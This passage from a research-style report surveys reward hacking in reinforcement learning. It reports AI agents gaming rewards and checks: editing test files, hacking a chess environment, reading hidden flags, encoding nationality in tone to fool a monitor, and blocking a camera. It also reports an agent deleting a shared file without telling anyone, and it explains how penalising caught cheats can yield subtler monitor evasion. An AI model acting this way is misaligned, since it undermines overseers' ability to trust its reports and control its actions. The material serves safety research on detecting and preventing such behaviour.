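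GiGPO helps in a small simulated shop, but it lowered accuracy on GAIA, a set of research questions. A small Gemma model answered 23.4% of them correctly before training, 34.3% after GRPO and only 13.3% after GiGPO.

### The case against step rewards

DeepSeek considered process reward models for R1 but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned grader also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a similar problem with a learned helpfulness reward, which the model could increase while getting worse at complex reasoning.

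Automatic labels are often wrong as well. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the model solves it from there only 10% of the time. If a step is labelled correct when at least one of eight continuations succeeds, this one will be labelled wrong with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. A wrong step can also be labelled correct if the model fixes the mistake in a later step.

Adding up step rewards allows reward hacking. If nine steps score 0.9 and a fatal mistake scores 0.1, the total is 8.2, and two harmless extra steps at 0.9 each raise it to 10. The PURE method instead values a solution by its worst remaining step, so adding harmless steps doesn't increase the reward. The self-assessments in Wang and colleagues' method have the same weakness as summed step rewards. An agent that succeeds in 10 steps and rates every step as good earns 1 for succeeding and 0.1 per step, for a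 total of 2, while one that fails after 50 steps with the same ratings earns 5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is not potential-based and could distort the final policy, so they phase it out.

Assigning credit to individual steps badly can work worse than not doing it at all. With an 8B model on a function-calling test, SCALE succeeded in 51.8% of attempts, compared with 46.3% without its success-based credit and 39.8% when each action was credited only with the immediate change in predicted success. Self-Credit's 8B model scored 28.9% when it assigned credit from its own citations without comparing attempts, below SUPO's 32.1%.

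DeepSeek's objections apply less to some agent methods than to others. A tool call is a natural unit, so defining a step is easier than in a chain of reasoning, though judging it is usually harder. GACA and GraphHCA calculate credit from the results of real attempts, so they have no learned grader to exploit. Process reward models and self-assessments can still be exploited. The evidence therefore favours dividing credit for the final result more precisely among the steps over rewarding steps that look good.

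These experiments used small models, however. Most had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion, compared with 660 billion for R1-Zero. The tasks were also short. ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps and WebShop usually 15, while Zhang notes that software agents routinely take 50 to 100 turns or more and research agents may run experiments for days. Longer tasks should make precise credit more useful but also harder to estimate, and attempts that last for days will seldom pass through identical states. Zhang found no systematic comparison of whether a fixed amount of computing is better used on more attempts with a single grade each or on fewer attempts with finer credit.

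## Safety evidence: what agents learn from imperfect rewards

Precise credit assignment reinforces cheating as effectively as honest work. If an agent passes its software tests by editing the test file, a good method will attribute the reward to that edit and make the agent more likely to repeat it. The theorems on hackable proxies don't show how often agents discover such cheats during training, or whether an agent that learns to cheat on one task will behave worse on others.

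### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of whether stronger agents exploit proxy rewards more. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxies, varying network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored them on the true rewards.

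In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a motorway from a slip road. The designer wants short journeys but rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to slow down. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and letting one more car in slows all 21 to 27. If the extra car stops instead, the average speed is 20 × 30/21, or 28.6. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward than merging, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

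As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly, when the agent switched to a different strategy. A designer who had watched only the smaller networks would have had little warning.

The kind of fault in a proxy seems to affect whether it does harm as networks grow. Of the four proxies that measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, one did harm. Of the four that measured a different quantity from the one the designer cared about, three did. The ninth, which monitored speed on only part of the road, also did harm. But there were only nine proxies, and longer training lowered the true reward with one that had seemed harmless.

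In another Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and collected more points. Greater capability can therefore make a fixed proxy work better or worse, depending on what the proxy leaves out. Pan and colleagues chose the proxies' faults themselves, so their results don't show how often stronger agents do harm when trained on an ordinary designer's reward.

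### Cheating rates in late 2026

Language models now provide much more data. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

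| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It reports that models with downloadable weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

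GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the strongest models available, but they cheat far less than the weaker models in the table, so greater capability doesn't necessarily lead to more cheating. Cheating rates also differ by a factor of almost eight between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, two models from the same company. Training therefore seems to affect cheating more than raw ability does.

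This doesn't contradict the traffic experiment, in which the reward stayed the same while the networks grew. The companies could also change their rewards, monitors and safety training between models, and we can't tell from the scores which of these changes helped. Even when the rate is low, the remaining cheats may still be sophisticated. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites June 2025 observations by METR, an independent evaluator, as evidence that reward hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as models have improved.

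### When cheating pays

A stronger model also has less need to cheat. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose success is worth 1, honest work succeeds with probability h and cheating with probability c. If the monitor catches a cheat with probability d and the penalty is P, cheating earns more on average when

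c − dP > h.

For example, suppose completing the task earns a reward of 1, cheating always works, and the monitor catches half of all cheats and deducts 1 each time. Cheating then earns 0.5 on average. An agent that can do the task honestly 90% of the time earns more by working honestly, while one that succeeds 10% of the time earns more by cheating. But ability can also help an agent avoid the monitor. If the chance of detection falls to 5%, cheating earns 0.95 on average, more than the 0.9 the better agent earns honestly.

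This predicts that models will cheat much more on tasks they can't do. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an extreme case. Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 runs.

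Cheating was also common in cybersecurity tests, where a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks. All but one cheated, by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the flag from the test system's files. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

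The measured cheating rate also depends on how closely auditors look. Kouremetis contrasts these results with an earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, which found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from a benchmark called Cybench. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to read each test run and flag any step that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models AISI tested cheated and that, when asked about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

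A falling rate of cheating is reassuring only if the harm per cheat doesn't grow faster than the rate falls. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more harmful when they work. Hu and colleagues note that reward hacks have already caused real incidents. They cite one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack.

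### Hacking a reward and seeking it

A model can also avoid cheating for a bad reason. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. The boat that circled in CoastRunners hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of a reward or a grader. Conversely, a model might notice that it could write the expected test answers into its program, but solve the task properly because it suspects that a grader would catch the cheating. A benchmark would record good behaviour, but the model might cheat if it thought nobody was checking.

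To measure reward-seeking, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about their graders. One of their tests concerns list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python. It works as follows:

1. Write synthetic articles, papers and textbooks according to which graders reward comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops.
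2. Train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The grader gap is the percentage of the time the first copy uses comprehensions minus the percentage for the second. If these are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. The gap is negative if the model follows the user's preference instead, and zero if neither preference affects the model's choice.

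The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. As *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains, a model that learns only that graders like comprehensions might conclude that users like them too, and write them to be helpful.

The researchers applied this test to versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap grew over the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, stayed comparatively flat and near zero. These other gaps serve as a control, because if later versions had simply learned the documents better, every gap should have widened.

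They found the same change in tests of honesty. In one, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the task. In another, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The early version behaved much the same whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completed tasks, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on this belief.

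The measure also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers knew. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards. The trained version's gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly changed far less.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more sensitive to its grader. However, it comes from a single training run, and released models also receive safety training, which could reduce the effect or merely hide it. The synthetic documents also described exactly what the grader rewarded, which a model in ordinary use would have to infer.

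The more serious worry is that a model that learns to cheat will also misbehave in ways that earn no reward. Hu and colleagues cite research suggesting that reward hacking could generalise to deception, cyberattacks, sabotage of research and help with harmful activities. An earlier Anthropic study investigated, in a controlled setting, how exploiting a badly specified task can in principle lead to more worrying behaviour. These studies make such generalisation plausible, but they don't establish how often it happens in ordinary training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as still "somewhat incoherent", but increasingly similar to a general drive to score well.

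### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

As a simplified example, suppose training contains 1,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one task, a trick that works only on that task can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If 10 come from each of 100 tasks, a trick specific to one task can be reinforced at most 10 times, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced all 1,000 times.

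*Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking can dominate by the end of training, even if it is very unlikely at the start, as long as training is varied enough. The rarer reward-seeking is initially, the more variety is required, roughly following a power law. The research group Geodesic uses another toy model to show how a model's starting tendencies affect later training through "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A common tendency appears in more attempts, so it receives more reward and becomes even more common.

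But doing what the user wants is also a general strategy. If every reward were correct, it would earn as much as reward-seeking in every environment, so training on varied environments would give reward-seeking no advantage. The advantage comes from environments with faulty rewards. Suppose cheating always succeeds unnoticed in 2% of environments and is impossible in the rest. If honest work succeeds half the time in the faulty ones, a reward-seeker earns 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 more per attempt on average. This difference is small, but it favors reward-seeking throughout training.

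Developers can reduce this pressure by fixing or removing environments that reward misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic reports that it has renewed its efforts to do so. Developers can also use inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly permit an exploit, so a model that uses it is still following instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions this technique as one reason why motives centred on scoring well are far from certain to arise.

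### Plans that nobody would approve

An agent with a long horizon can prepare a cheat several steps in advance. Each step may look harmless, and an overseer may not see how they fit together. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking if the cheat needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Their method, *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), tries to remove the incentive for such plans even when nobody can detect them.

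Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected return. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

rₜ + fₜ,

where fₜ is an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. In the basic policy gradient, rₜ + fₜ takes the place of the return Gₜ. This amounts to setting the discount factor to 0 and letting the overseer supply all the foresight.

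For example, an overseer who knows the office building can approve the delivery robot's choice of lift immediately, so the robot doesn't have to work out hours later which choice earned the reward. The robot also has no reason to roll back and forth to collect a one-sided bonus for moving forward, because moving back earns less than moving forward at that step, and the later bonus doesn't count.

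Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the two that used language models, they trained it with exactly the same rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash turned a written request into ten software tests and then wrote a program to pass them. It received one reward if the tests were correct and another if the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ten tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the reward for passing did not affect how the model wrote the tests, so training did not encourage it to make them easy. The model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

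In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to grant the loan, using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had biased the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It wrote that a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little disposable income. The monitor almost never flagged this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's accuracy fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on them. The MONA model's accuracy stayed the same, at about the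 highest level possible without using nationality.

The third setting was a small grid with two blocks and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected the first block going in. An agent could obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole. If the honest route took 10 steps and the cheat took 40, the honest route would earn 0.9 and the cheat 1.6. Agents that optimised over a long horizon learned to obstruct the camera, and MONA agents did not.

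In the grid, the researchers also made the overseer's judgement less accurate. When it was poor, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed to solve the task. Looking slightly further ahead helped. Even when the overseer's judgement was very inaccurate, some range of horizons was long enough to solve the task and short enough to avoid the cheat, but a designer wouldn't know that range in advance.

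### What MONA gives up

MONA's protection requires that the approval not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried judging each loan summary by the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it. The model soon learned to convey nationality to the copy through the tone of the summary, and it started cheating again. Most of the credit assignment methods for language agents work backwards from real results, so they would undo MONA's protection in the same way. An engineer has to choose between letting the agent learn from what worked and limiting it to what an overseer expected to work.

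MONA's main drawback is that it blocks good plans the overseer doesn't recognise, along with the bad ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move beforehand, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

The agent also learns the overseer's mistakes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. In MONA, the overseer's approval is based largely on such beliefs. If an overseer wrongly thinks that long reports lead to better decisions, the agent will learn to write long reports, and no later result will correct it.

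MONA also does not prevent cheats that take one step. In the programming task, the model could still have copied the expected test answers into its program, and a chatbot can still flatter a user in a single reply. An agent trained with MONA can also still try to mislead the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025 because they thought better monitoring was enough. The experiments support the method's logic, but the two with language models had only two steps per episode, so they provide little evidence about whether people could give useful approval for a task that takes days.

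### Does inefficiency protect?

Models may not learn elaborate cheats from training at all. GRPO could not teach a model secret codes that the model never produced, and for the same reason it can't teach an exploit that the model never attempts.

How much this protects depends on how the agent behaves at the start of training. Suppose an exploit requires 40 correct choices between two options, and training consists of 5.3 million attempts, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. An agent that chooses at random has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding the exploit during training. A model that already makes each choice correctly 90% of the time completes all 40 in 1.5% of attempts, so it would find the exploit about 78,000 times. Pre-training removes most of the search needed to find exploits, just as it does for intended solutions.

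Once a model has found an exploit, training reinforces it most strongly on tasks where honest attempts fail. If one of 16 attempts succeeds by cheating and the rest fail, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of about 3.9. If eight honest attempts also succeed, the cheat and the honest successes each get an advantage of only 0.88. Training on very hard tasks is therefore riskier than training on tasks the model can often do, unless the grader is almost impossible to fool.

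The experimental evidence is mixed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily generalize cheating from one problem to another. In supervised training, the GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily.

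By contrast, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games without being told to. The loopholes included a misleading measure of success, a reward the model could tamper with and a task in which it graded itself. A loophole built into a simple game is easier to find than one in most real tasks. But the chess and cybersecurity tests show that finished models try exploits even without training on the specific task. Those models had already been through reinforcement learning, so the tests can't show how much of this behavior came from text and how much from earlier rewards.

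An accident in the loan experiment shows how strongly a model's initial tendencies can affect what it learns. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. It still avoided mentioning nationality and encoded it in the tone of the summary instead. The researchers think this happened because the model already tended to avoid the subject, so it rarely tried the simpler, higher-reward option.

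Inefficiency therefore protects best against exploits that are unfamiliar to the model, and this protection weakens as models gain knowledge and train more. Inefficiency also creates a risk, because learning from rewards takes so many attempts that developers need large numbers of tasks with automatic graders. If 1% of 10,000 such tasks are faulty, the model trains on 100 faulty ones, and nobody can check every task as carefully as a single reward for a robot.

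### Better checkers and changed instructions

Adding a monitor and penalising the cheats it catches can teach a model to cheat less visibly. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts a model makes 90 obvious cheats and 10 subtle ones, and the monitor catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 82 in total. If training then replaces the obvious cheats with subtle ones, the monitor catches only 10, a fall of 88%, even though the model still cheats 100 times. Baum concludes that more training can make such a system less safe, because the model gets better at evading the monitor.

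Hu and colleagues propose a different use of the monitor, called GRAFT. When the monitor detects a cheat, GRAFT confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Deleting them can also remove cheats that the monitor missed, presumably because detected and missed cheats rely on some of the same learned features. The tests used small models and simple monitors, so it is too early to know whether GRAFT works for larger models.

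Changing what the grader is asked can also help. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or by whether it found a behaviour they had planted. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established.

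They then had a judge pick the better of two investigations of the same model, and made half the training cases harmless so that raising false alarms would not earn a higher reward. The auditor scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms. The auditor gains less from exaggerating when its reports are compared, although a judge can still prefer the more convincing of two bad reports.

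Telling a model not to cheat also works to some extent. In the cybersecurity tests by Kouremetis, a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given the instructions. The method of cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system, which could do more damage outside a test.

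Audits before release may miss the problem if they contain only tasks that a model can do honestly. Anthropic acknowledged in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution, so the only honest response is to report failure.
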